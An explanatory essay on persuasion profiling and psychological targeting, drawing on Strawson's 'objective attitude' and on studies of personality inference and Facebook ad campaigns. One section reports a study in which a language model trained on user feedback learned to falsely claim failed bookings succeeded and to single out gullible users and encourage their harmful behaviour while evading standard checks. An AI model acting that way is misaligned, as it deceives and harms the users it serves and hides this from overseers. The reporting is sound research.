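# Persuasion profiling, psychographic targeting and the objective attitude toward persons

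## What does it mean to treat a person as something to be managed?

Persuasion profiling is the practice of recording which kinds of appeal get each person to act. In psychographic targeting, the sender estimates someone's personality and fits the message to that estimate. Shops, advertisers, health programmes and political campaigns have tried one or the other. Both techniques raise an older moral worry about managing people instead of reasoning with them.

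Say you have looked at a winter coat and decided not to buy it. A friend thinks you are wrong. You explain that your old coat is still warm and that you need the money for rent. The friend points out that the old one lets in water, but has no answer about the rent and drops the subject.

Now suppose an online shop sells the same coat. On your first visit, you read under the picture that only two are left, and you leave. The next day you read that a mountain guide recommends the coat, and you leave again. On your third visit you read that it is the shop's best-selling coat, and you buy it. The software stores the result. One sale proves little, so the software keeps testing, but when you come back for boots, it first shows you what other customers bought. In *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, Kaptein (2011) built a system like this. It learned its customers' responses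 as they shopped and brought in more revenue than a version that did not adapt.

All three lines about the coat may be true and even useful. A coat can be nearly sold out because it is good, and Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, point out that such mental shortcuts often help people judge a product quickly and fairly accurately. The friend and the shop differ in how they choose what to tell you next. The friend listens to your reasons and tries to answer them, while the shop's software picks the next line based on what you did after the last one, without taking account of reasons such as the rent.

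### Strawson's two attitudes

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave the best-known description of this difference in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy on whether praise and blame would still make sense if earlier causes fixed everything that people do. Some philosophers of his day defended blame and punishment as useful for steering behaviour. Strawson thought that this defence left out something vital, which he looked for in ordinary dealings between people. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson’s Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*, call the lecture one of the most influential papers of twentieth-century analytic philosophy.

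Strawson begins with how much we care about other people's intentions toward us. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. Similarly, you feel grateful for a benefit that someone meant you to have, but not for a lucky side effect of their plans. Strawson calls these responses *reactive attitudes*, and he includes forgiveness, hurt feelings and the love of two adults for each other among them. They rest on a demand that other people show us some goodwill, or at least no malice or indifferent disregard. To take the *participant attitude* toward someone is to deal with them on these terms, as a person who answers to you and to whom you answer, and whom you can resent, thank or argue with.

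In Strawson's account, to take the *objective attitude* toward a person is to see them as an object of social policy or a subject for treatment, as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude takes over when an excuse such as "He's only a child" gives us reason to set aside resentment and related attitudes toward the person altogether, at least for now. Excuses such as "She didn't know" and "He was pushed" only give us reason not to resent one injury, and they leave the person who caused it as responsible as anyone else.

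Strawson allows the objective attitude to include fear, repulsion, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or anger. He writes that if your attitude toward someone is wholly objective, you may fight him but not quarrel with him, and you may talk to him and even negotiate, but "you cannot reason with him". At most you can pretend to. This is relevant to the coat shop because its lines have the form of reasons, whatever the grounds for displaying them.

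Bennett (2008), in *Accountability (II)*, explains more plainly that to adopt the objective attitude toward something is to inquire into its structure or workings. Strawson had warmly approved an earlier version of Bennett's exposition, so this explanation has some authority. Many people find that a thorough study of how someone works crowds out resentment and gratitude, but Bennett could not explain exactly why. He hoped that Strawson would do better, but Strawson did not take up the problem. The opposition between the two attitudes is therefore an observation about human minds and does not prove that nobody could hold both. Strawson himself called them profoundly opposed but "not altogether exclusive of each other".

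Strawson thinks the objective attitude is the right one to take toward some people. We think of a very young child's tiresome behaviour in terms of training. When severe mental illness has put ordinary relationships out of someone's reach, he holds that no other civilised attitude is available. (His 1962 terms for such people are now dated.) He also allows for mixed cases. Parents' attitude has to shift gradually as their child becomes responsible. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient, but aims to make that suspension unnecessary.

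The lecture's most important point for profiling is that we can also take the objective attitude toward normal, mature adults. Strawson gives three motives for doing so, which are refuge from the strains of involvement, help in settling a policy, and curiosity. Someone settling a policy toward a person concentrates on understanding "how he works". Strawson writes that we may handle people in our own interest, our side's, society's, or even theirs, so good intentions toward a person do not by themselves take us out of the objective attitude. A health service that studies which reminder gets its members to exercise could fit his description as well as a shop does.

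McGeer writes in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* that to the extent that we take an engineering approach to other people's behaviour, we stop demanding and showing respect for one another as morally responsible beings, which is a vital feature of ordinary relationships. Strawson also noted that anyone who recommended the objective attitude toward all offenders could address the advice only "to the powerful, the authorities", since only they could take such an approach on a large scale.

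Strawson thought that people cannot keep up the objective attitude toward normal adults for long. He had in mind one person facing another. Software can go on testing appeals indefinitely, though it is open to dispute whether the software, or the company that runs it, has any attitude toward a customer.

### Profiles, targeting and manipulation

A *susceptibility* is a feature of a person that makes a certain kind of appeal more likely to persuade them. It is not necessarily a weakness, since a person can be susceptible to good evidence.

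A *trait profile* is an estimate of someone's lasting characteristics, such as extraversion, that another party infers from data about them. A *persuasion profile* can leave character aside. Kaptein and van Halteren use the term for a collection of estimates of how well different kinds of appeal work on one individual. They distinguish six kinds, following the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- reciprocity, the pull to return a favour
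- scarcity
- authority
- commitment, the wish to stay consistent with what one has said or done
- consensus, or doing as other people do
- liking for the person who asks

The coat shop tried scarcity, then authority, then consensus. Its record could be useful even if nobody knows why consensus works on you. All six strategies are ways of asking that can be used for any request, so estimates a company gathers while selling coats might also help it sell boots, or help a fitness coach get you running. Keeping a record on each person makes commercial sense because people respond quite differently. Kaptein and van Halteren cite earlier work in which appeals to authority raised compliance on average but could backfire with up to 35% of people.

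*Psychographic targeting*, which psychologists usually call psychological targeting, means choosing or writing messages to fit people's inferred psychological traits. *Privacy in the Age of Psychological Targeting* (Matz, Appel and Kosinski, 2020) defines it as inferring these traits from digital footprints, such as Facebook Likes, tweets or credit card records, in order to influence attitudes, emotions or behaviour at scale. LSE Business Review's *Rethinking privacy in the age of psychological targeting* (2019) gives a mild example, in which a company that knows someone is extraverted can recommend things that suit a sociable person. The practice has a bad reputation largely because of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

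*Microtargeting* is a wider term for sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them, whether or not the data is psychological. A campaign that writes to homeowners in one district about property tax is microtargeting, even if it knows nothing about their personalities.

*Rational persuasion* is influence that works by giving people reasons they can assess for themselves, as the friend did with the leaking coat. *Manipulation* is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think objectionable. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and will not use force. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, or find something she fears and heighten the fear. These tactics could all reasonably be called manipulation,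 but philosophers have not agreed on what unites them. Not all influence that falls between argument and force seems to be manipulation. It would be odd, for example, to use the word for dressing up for a job interview, though this is an attempt to make an impression by means other than reasons.

### From data to effect

The psychologist Sandra Matz describes psychological targeting as moving from information about what we do, to knowledge of who we are, to prescriptions of what we should do. Judging the process morally requires finer divisions, because different companies may carry out different parts of it and a person may object to one part but not another. It helps to separate five stages.

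1. *Collection.* Someone gathers data about a person. As Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, in *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, explain, the data behind a persuasion profile may be a questionnaire that the person fills in, or it may be the person's behaviour.
2. *Inference.* From the data, someone estimates the person's traits, or how the person is likely to respond to an appeal.
3. *Storage.* Someone keeps the estimate in a form that they can connect with the same person later. This does not take a name. Kaptein and van Halteren note that a system needs only to tell one individual from another, and a cookie in a web browser is often enough.
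4. *Deployment.* Someone uses the profile to choose, write or time a message to the person. The work can run in either direction: *Personality Science in the Digital Age* distinguishes matching content to an audience from matching an audience to content.
5. *Effect.* The person does something different because of the message, or does not. It can be hard to tell. Kaptein and van Halteren imagine a digital coach that prompts someone to run for thirty minutes, after which the person runs for twenty minutes, fourteen hours later. The prompt may have partly worked, or the run may have had nothing to do with it.

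The process can stop partway. A company may hold a profile for years and never use it, and a message that fits its recipient perfectly may change nothing. The stages can also form a loop. When the coat shop displayed its first line, it had no profile of you, and it collected data about you by trying to sell you a coat. With each later attempt, it both used the record and added to it.

Friends do something similar on a small scale. A friend remembers that you hate being rushed and waits for a quiet moment to bring up the coat. Few people would object, so the stages alone don't show whether anyone has done wrong.

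Manipulation may begin with deployment, or only with certain kinds of deployment, and it is unclear whether an attempt that has no effect should count. Another question is whether the earlier stages can wrong a person by themselves, even if no message ever follows. Matz and colleagues want the privacy debate to move beyond who collects which data and toward how people use the data, which shifts attention to the later stages. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, give a reason to look at the earlier ones too. They describe a person who believes that others are inferior because of their race or sex, but who respects their rights in everything he does and never lets them find out. They hold that the belief is still insulting. Philosophers use the term *doxastic wronging* for wronging someone by what one believes about them, or by how one came to believe it, apart from any action.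 An entry in a shop's database saying that you tend to buy what other people buy is much less hostile than that belief and may be perfectly accurate, but it is also an estimate of what will move you, which someone made without asking you and keeps for later use.

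## How does a system learn what will move a particular person?

The coat shop learned about you by trying appeals on you and counting how often each one worked. A company can also estimate what sort of person you are from traces you left elsewhere, and then guess what would appeal to someone like that. A chatbot can pick up clues from the way you write and adapt its replies within a single conversation. These methods use different data and go wrong in different ways. They also differ in whether anyone has to experiment on you first, which affects what you could reasonably object to.

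### From Likes to personality scores

Psychologists who infer personality from data mostly use the *Big Five*, a model that describes people by five fairly stable traits. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* lists them as openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Openness is roughly an appetite for new ideas and experiences, and neuroticism is a tendency to worry and get upset. The traits are continuous, so the model gives each person a position on five scales rather than sorting people into extraverts and introverts. People normally learn their positions by answering a questionnaire.

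*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) tested whether Facebook Likes could replace the questionnaire. A Like is a click that shows approval of something on Facebook, such as a band, a brand or a joke, and at the time Likes were public by default. The study drew on the Likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had used the Facebook application myPersonality. More than 54,000 of them had also taken a 20-question personality test.

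The researchers began with a table that had a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held a 1 if the person had liked the item and a 0 if not. Nearly all the cells held zeros, since people had 170 Likes on average. The researchers then condensed the table using singular-value decomposition, a standard technique that finds patterns of Likes that tend to occur together. This replaced each person's 55,814 entries with 100 numbers, called components, which show how strongly that person's Likes follow each pattern.

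The next step was ordinary regression. The computer looked for the weights that best turned people's components into their known test scores:

predicted score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here the Cs are one person's components, the βs are the weights, the same for everybody, and α is a constant. For attributes with two values, such as Democrat or Republican, the researchers used logistic regression, which produces a probability instead of a score. To check that the weights would work on new people, the researchers fitted them on nine tenths of the sample, predicted the attributes of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone.

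They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 would mean the predictions were useless and 1 that they fitted perfectly. The correlation was .43 for openness and .40 for extraversion. *Toward Psychoinformatics* gives the range for all five traits as .29 to .43, which puts the other three at about .3. Later research has found much the same accuracy. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, who pooled studies of many kinds of social media data.

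| Trait | Correlation from Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | Correlation in the meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .43 | .39 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .40 |
| Conscientiousness | about .3 | .35 |
| Neuroticism | about .3 | .33 |
| Agreeableness | about .3 | .29 |

Kosinski and colleagues note that for openness, the Likes were about as informative as the test itself. This is partly because the short test was weak. When the same people took it twice, their two openness scores correlated at only .50.

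A correlation of .40 is only a rough guide to any one person, because the predictions account for just 16% of the variation in people's scores (.40 squared). Suppose an extraversion scale has an average of 50, with about two thirds of people between 40 and 60, and your Likes produce a prediction one standard deviation above the average prediction. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate of your score is 54, but 95% of people with the same prediction would score between about 36 and 72, so you could easily be an introvert. A company that used the predictions to divide people into a more extraverted half and a less extraverted half would put about 63% of them in the right half, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

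A company with a million customers may be happy with guesses about their personalities that are right only on average, because it profits if the guesses beat chance often enough to cover their cost. That average is not much comfort to you if the company guesses wrong about you.

The results for two-valued attributes look much more impressive, but they describe a test on pairs. Kosinski and colleagues report 95% for telling African Americans from white Americans, 85% for Democrats from Republicans, and 88% for gay men from straight men. The last figure means that if you pick one gay man and one straight man at random, the model will give the gay man the higher probability of being gay 88% of the time. Picking gay men out of a crowd is harder because few of the men are gay. In the study, 4.3% of the men counted as gay because their profiles said they were interested only in men. Suppose the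 model is set to flag 80% of gay men and therefore also flags 20% of straight men, which is roughly what a score of 88% allows. Out of 1,000 men from the study, it would flag about 34 who were gay and 191 who were straight.

Some of the predictive Likes are easy to explain and others are not. Liking "Science" went with high intelligence, but so did liking curly fries, and the researchers saw no obvious connection. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied mostly on popular Likes such as Britney Spears, each only a weak clue. It is therefore hard to hide a trait by being careful about what you Like, since you cannot know which harmless-looking Likes will count.

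The method needs test results from some people, but not from the person being profiled. Once the volunteers had supplied both their Likes and their test answers, anyone with the resulting weights could apply them to a stranger's Likes. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies, governments or even Facebook friends could do this to large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge.

A trait profile does not show what to say to the person, however. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that insurance advertisements might emphasise security to neurotic people and stress threats to emotionally stable ones. This is a guess about how neurotic people respond to advertising, and data about Likes cannot confirm it. Whether matched advertisements sell more is a separate question.

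### From responses to a persuasion profile

A persuasion profile avoids this gap because it records responses to the appeals themselves. Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles, who developed the idea, found that personality tests are not a good substitute for such a record. In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012), they had 179 students rate science-fiction novels, each presented with a supposed reason for its selection, such as high sales. Appeals to what other people liked raised the ratings on average, but the estimated effect was negative for about 41% of the students, though statistically clear for only about 13%. In a second experiment, 70 students rated books in three sessions about a week apart. The differences between people largely persisted, so they were not just a matter of mood. Scores on personality questionnaires explained only a small part of these differences.

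A seller has some reason to pick one appeal for each customer, because combining appeals may persuade less well than using one. In *Combining multiple influence strategies to increase consumer compliance* (Kaptein and Duplinsky, 2013), 44 students imagined that they had survived a plane crash in northern Canada and ranked twelve items by usefulness. They then received advice and could change their rankings. They were told that the advice came from an Arctic expert, from other successful students, or from both. Students who were told it came from both followed it less than those who were told of only one source. Each group had only 10 to 12 students, but a single appeal also did better than a combination in an online advertising campaign.

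Suppose the coat shop has shown you 25 lines about various products. Ten used social proof (the appeal to consensus), and you bought the product three of those times. Ten used authority, and you bought once. Five used scarcity, and you never bought.

The obvious estimates are 30%, 10% and zero, but five failures are too few to show that scarcity will never work on you. Kaptein and van Halteren handle this with a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record so far. Before any trials, the shop can start with Beta(1, 1), a flat curve on which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. Each success then adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. The estimate is the curve's average, which is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

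| Appeal | Successes | Curve | Estimated success rate | Chance that the shop shows it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 3 of 10 | Beta(4, 8) | 4/12, or 33% | 75% |
| Authority | 1 of 10 | Beta(2, 10) | 2/12, or 17% | 13% |
| Scarcity | 0 of 5 | Beta(1, 6) | 1/7, or 14% | 12% |

The last column comes from *Thompson sampling*, a rule for choosing the next appeal. The computer draws one random number from each curve, with more plausible rates more likely to come up, and shows the appeal with the highest draw. After only ten trials, the true rate for social proof could plausibly be anything from 11% to 61%, so a shop that always used the appeal with the highest estimate might get stuck on one that did well early by chance.

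If the draws are 0.29 for social proof, 0.21 for authority and 0.08 for scarcity, you read that the boots are a best-seller. If they are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.31 another time, you read that only two pairs are left. The shop tries scarcity again even though its estimate is the lowest. If you buy the boots, scarcity's curve becomes Beta(2, 6) and its estimate rises to 2/8. If you don't, the curve becomes Beta(1, 7) and the estimate falls to 1/8. Scarcity is almost as likely as authority to come up next, because the shop has tried it only half as often and its estimate is less certain. As the record grows, the curves get narrower and the computer experiments less.

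Kaptein and van Halteren use this rule under the name of randomised probability matching. They would not start from a flat curve, though, if they already had data about other people. Imagine that authority works 70% of the time across all customers but has worked on you in only three of ten attempts. The best estimate for you lies between the two figures. Their formula for it is

estimated rate = (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

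where k is the number of successes in n attempts on you, μ is the success rate among other people, and M is the number of attempts that this outside information is worth. If M is 10, the estimate is (3 + 7) / (10 + 10), or 50%. For a new customer, k and n are both zero and the formula gives 70%. The shop therefore has an estimate for you before it has tried anything, and your own behaviour gradually outweighs other people's.

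These calculations don't explain why an appeal works. If you buy a product after being told it is a best-seller, you may trust the judgement of crowds, or the message may have happened to appear just after payday. The appeal's score rises in either case. With enough trials, such coincidences should mostly average out, but the record still won't contain your reasons.

The method requires only a way to recognise you, several ways of making the same request, and a result the system can observe. Kaptein and van Halteren imagine a screen that encourages people to use a revolving door, which keeps heat in, instead of the sliding door beside it. One camera could recognise each visitor's face and record which door they took, and the screen could display whatever had worked on them before. The researchers tested the method in a six-month trial with 1,129 users of a device that tracks physical activity.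 The service emailed reminders to people who had not uploaded their data for some days, and chose the kind of appeal in each one based on how that person had responded to earlier emails. Adapting the emails this way made them more effective.

Trait inference can produce an estimate about someone the company has never contacted. Response learning can refine its estimates only by repeatedly trying to influence the person, including with appeals the system predicts will fail.

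### What a language model can infer from text

Kosinski and colleagues had to fit new weights for every attribute they wanted to predict. With a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a user only has to supply some text and ask what the writer is like. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026) reports that Peters and Matz found language models could predict personality from social media posts about as well as models built for that purpose.

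Chat histories are richer than most social media posts, because people bring their work, health and family problems to chatbots over months or years. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also gave their age, gender and country. About a third of the messages contained personal information. The researchers removed every message that a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, flagged as openly stating something like the writer's age, gender or religion. They then asked the same model to infer age group, gender and country from the rest.

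On the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false ones, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always naming the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The model needed only the first 5% of the history for at least half of the people whose gender or country it settled on correctly. Llama-3.3 is well behind the best models of 2026, which might do better.

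The errors followed a pattern. The model recognised only half of the women as women and correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It placed about half of the Pakistanis outside Pakistan, often in the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its answers and found that they relied on the same few stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. Someone who fits these stereotypes loses privacy quickly, while a fifty-year-old woman in Lahore who writes software may get an inaccurate profile and has no easy way to find out.

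Age and gender may help a system guess at a person's susceptibilities, but they are not susceptibilities themselves. A small pilot study by Seki and Tahara comes closer because it covered personality and values. Fifteen Japanese users who had paid for ChatGPT for more than six months asked it to list facts and inferences about them under 18 headings, then rated each item from 1 to 6 for correctness. They gave a 5 or 6 to about 71% of the inferences from one version of GPT-5.2 and about 72% of those from the other version tested.

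These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people readily accept vague and flattering descriptions of themselves, and Seki and Tahara did not compare the inferences with personality tests. The model's "Not applicable" answers are more revealing. GPT-5.2 Thinking, one of the two versions, gave that answer for seven of the fifteen users when asked to infer their place of origin. It never did so for personality or values, even though it found no explicit statement about personality from seven of the users. It thus guessed most readily on subjects where a wrong answer is hardest to catch.

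An assistant may also keep what it infers. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an assistant's memory, which preserves information between conversations, from its *user model*, the information about a person that the system uses to make a decision. A user model may be a few saved notes, a readable profile, or a string of numbers that nobody can read directly. It often keeps a general preference or routine rather than the original wording. If an assistant suggests vegetarian restaurants to someone whose request did not mention food preferences, it may be drawing on such a model. Li and colleagues showed that outsiders who deal with a person's assistant can recover some of this hidden information by making ordinary requests and watching what it chooses.

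Most people would be glad if an assistant remembered that they are vegetarian. But a user model that helps the assistant phrase an explanation well for a particular person could also help it phrase a sales pitch to them.

### Learning to target without a profile

In all these cases, somebody set out to profile people, but a language model can also learn to single out susceptible people when its developers train it only to satisfy users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

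AI companies usually improve a model by paying people to judge its answers, but they also have a commercial interest in using ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are free and plentiful and could help tailor answers to each user. Williams and colleagues set up a small version of this kind of training on user feedback with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, and each simulated user then gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training made the kinds of answers that got a thumbs up more likely and the kinds that got a thumbs down less likely. The researchers repeated this cycle several times.

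The study used four kinds of conversation. In one, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed, and users could not see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about something harmful they badly wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them.

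Real people often value honest advice, so the researchers next divided the therapy users into two groups. *Gameable* users gave a thumbs up when the model encouraged their harmful wishes, and the others rewarded appropriate advice. The model was not told which group each user belonged to, but it saw a short background text about them. The text implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions.

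Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. The effect did not depend on the exact clue, as it also appeared when the background texts did not describe the gameable users as gullible. This is what one would expect from training on user approval. The gameable users approved of encouragement and the rest approved of suitable advice, so a model that could tell them apart scored highest.

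Williams and colleagues also examined how such a model justifies its answers. They had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning in a scratchpad that users could not see, and gave it the same user twice, once with each type of background. When the model encouraged something harmful, its reasoning almost always appealed to the user's well-being. Quite often it also described manipulating or deceiving the user, supposedly for the user's own good. Openly harmful motives were rare. The researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning, yet its reasoning had shifted to support whatever behaviour had earned approval, which they compare to motivated reasoning in people. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers, so the scratchpad is not enough to determine whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

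The targeting was hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. For the booking conversations, the researchers had another language model remove harmful examples from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to notice.

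The study's main weakness is that all the users were simulated and the researchers decided in advance that some would reward bad advice, so it cannot show how many real people would. But the argument holds if even a small minority would, and the same pattern of harmful behaviour appeared when the researchers trained models from another family, Gemma-2, including a much larger one.

This sort of learning does not fit neatly into the stages of collection, inference, storage and deployment. Training gave the model a general habit, and the conversation supplied the clue about the individual, without anyone recording that a particular user was susceptible. The coat shop has to try several sales pitches on you before it knows much about you, but a model like this one could treat you as susceptible from your first message because of what it had learned from other people.

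Ordinary chatbots may not adapt to people in this way. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) measured how often five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, used persuasive techniques when nobody had asked them to persuade. The researchers took questions from four Reddit forums, about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work, and had language models play users with 15 styles of reply, such as argumentative, emotional or factual. All but three of the 7,657 replies they analysed contained at least one persuasive technique.

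That number is less alarming than it looks because the definition of persuasion is so broad. The most common technique, found in 69% of replies, was the appeal to logic, and the list also included evidence and encouragement, so a good answer to a tax question will usually count as persuasion. Highly rated human comments on the same Reddit posts also contained a technique 63% of the time. The researchers point out that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades anyone.

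The techniques varied by topic and by model. Encouragement appeared in 53% of the replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall, and Qwen3 offered more affirmation while Claude Sonnet 4 offered more logic and evidence. The user's style of reply made little difference, which suggests that the models had a standard manner for each subject and were not working out what would move each person. However, the study varied how people answered but not who they were, so it doesn't show what an assistant might do with months of stored information about someone. Experiments on whether personal information makes a chatbot more persuasive address that question more directly.

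### Who builds these profiles

Retailers were inferring private facts about their customers before Kosinski and colleagues published their study. The study cites a large American chain that predicted from shopping records which customers were pregnant and sent them well-timed offers. Persuasion profiling also moved quickly from research into business. Kaptein co-founded the company Science Rockstars, and Cardinal Path wondered in a marketing article, *Persuasion Profiling*, whether the technique would be the next major way to turn website visitors into buyers.

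The statistical method is now easy to buy or copy. The software vendor Aampe's *Thompson Sampling* presents it as a way to decide which advertisement, product recommendation or phone notification to show, using the same Beta curves as in the coat shop example. The piece is promotional, so it is better evidence of what vendors offer than of how well the method works. Such a system may also choose between pictures, prices or times of day instead of Cialdini's principles, and it still ends up with a record of what each person responds to.

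Companies that run chatbots may be in the best position to learn what will move a particular person. Zaman and Garimella describe these companies moving rapidly from subscriptions toward advertising, with sponsored placements targeted by users' behaviour. Web advertisers have traditionally needed cookies and other trackers to follow people from site to site, but a chatbot company already has the conversations and a language model that can summarise them.

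Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT histories of 212 Indian users with the same people's Google and YouTube records to see how much such conversations add to older sources. The chat histories were the best source for inferring age, education and voting preference. Google searches were better for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. Even the best result for voting preference was poor, with an F1 of 0.52. A company with both kinds of record could use each to infer the traits it is better for.

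A chatbot company may match an advertisement to the subject the user has just raised, as a search engine does when someone looks up winter coats. It may also use what it has inferred about the user from months of earlier chats. It could even train the chatbot on whether users buy the advertised product. The incentive would then resemble the one Williams and colleagues studied, with purchases in place of thumbs up. Zaman and Garimella give no evidence that any company trains a chatbot this way.

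## Do advertisements matched to personality work better?

A company that knows you are an introvert still has to guess which advertisements appeal to introverts. Early tests of such guesses were mostly surveys and laboratory experiments. For *Personalized Persuasion* (2012), Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen wrote five advertisements for the same mobile phone, each aimed at one of the Big Five traits, and asked 324 people to rate them. On the whole, people rated an advertisement higher the better it suited their own personality. But people can rate an advertisement highly without buying the phone, and outside a survey they can ignore the advertisement.

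In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues describe three advertising campaigns they ran on Facebook, which reached about 3.7 million people. Users could scroll past the advertisements or spend real money.

### Three campaigns on Facebook

Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by what people had liked, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used the myPersonality data, which held both Likes and personality scores, to work out the average extraversion of the people who had liked each item. "Stargate" and "Computers" were typical of introverts, while "Making People Laugh" and the band Slightly Stoopid were typical of extraverts. For the first campaign, they used only Likes whose followers were close to average on the other four traits. They entered one list of Likes to reach an introverted audience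 and another to reach an extraverted one, and a single Like from a list put someone in that audience. The researchers did not profile anyone individually, and because Facebook reported only totals, they never learned who these people were.

Likes were an imprecise way to identify introverts. In the myPersonality data, followers of the extraverted Likes scored 0.54 standard deviations above average on extraversion, while followers of the introverted Likes scored only 0.20 below. If scores varied about as much within each audience as they do in general, about 71% of the extraverted audience were more extraverted than average, but only 58% of the introverted audience were more introverted than average. Matz and colleagues argue that their results are a conservative estimate because a company with people's full histories could sort them more accurately.

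The first campaign ran for a week and sold beauty products to British women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts. One of the lines for extraverts was "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and one for introverts was "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Each audience got both kinds, which produced four combinations:

| Audience | Purchases after introvert advertisements | Purchases after extravert advertisements |
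|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 121 of 762,197 people (15.9 per 100,000) | 62 of 762,218 people (8.1 per 100,000) |
| Extraverted | 90 of 791,270 people (11.4 per 100,000) | 117 of 814,308 people (14.4 per 100,000) |

The matched combinations together produced 238 purchases among 1,576,505 people, or 15.1 per 100,000. The mismatched ones produced 152 among 1,553,488, or 9.8 per 100,000. The purchase rate was therefore 54% higher with matching, or about five extra purchases for every 100,000 people reached. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few purchases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 25% to 90% higher.

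About 330 people per 100,000 clicked whether the advertisement was matched or mismatched, but 4.6% of those who clicked on a matched one went on to buy, compared with 3.0% for a mismatched one. This is a little odd, because you would expect a more appealing advertisement to attract more clicks. Perhaps the matched advertisements drew people more serious about buying, or perhaps Facebook showed them to different people.

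The second campaign promoted a crossword app and matched its advertisements to openness instead of extraversion. The advertisement for people high in openness invited them to unleash their creativity, and the one for more conventional people described the crossword as an all-time favourite that had challenged players for generations.

The third had only one audience, women aged 35 and over who liked certain mobile games. Their Likes suggested they leaned toward introversion. The researchers compared the company's standard text for its puzzle game, which advertised "intense action and brain-bending puzzles", with a quieter one: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

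The next table puts the three campaigns on the same scale. It compares matched advertisements with mismatched ones in the first two campaigns and with the standard text in the third.

| Campaign | Clicks per 100,000 people, matched and comparison | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people, matched and comparison | Extra purchases or installs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 330 and 331 | 15.1 and 9.8 (54% more) | 5 |
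| Crossword app | 1,523 and 1,109 (37% more) | 661 and 507 (30% more) | 154 |
| Puzzle game | 734 and 563 (30% more) | 374 and 324 (15% more) | 50 |

Matz and colleagues summarise these results as up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. These percentages don't show how much the campaigns differed. The beauty campaign had the largest percentage gain but by far the smallest absolute gain, because very few people bought anything.

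### Who saw which advertisement?

The ideal way to test whether an advertisement's wording makes people buy is to take a large group of introverts and choose at random which advertisement each of them sees. Any later difference in sales, beyond what chance would produce, would then come from the advertisements. The 2017 paper uses the language of such an experiment, calling its beauty campaign a "between-subjects, full-factorial design", but the advertisements were not assigned at random. The researchers chose the audiences and the advertisements, and Facebook's software chose which members of an audience would see which one.

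Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) made this objection in a letter, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Dean Eckles had earlier worked with Kaptein on persuasion profiles. The three pointed out that Facebook tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it, so the introverts who saw the quiet beauty advertisements may have differed from those who saw the loud ones. If more of the introverts who saw the quiet advertisements were already shopping for make-up, that group would have bought more whatever the wording.

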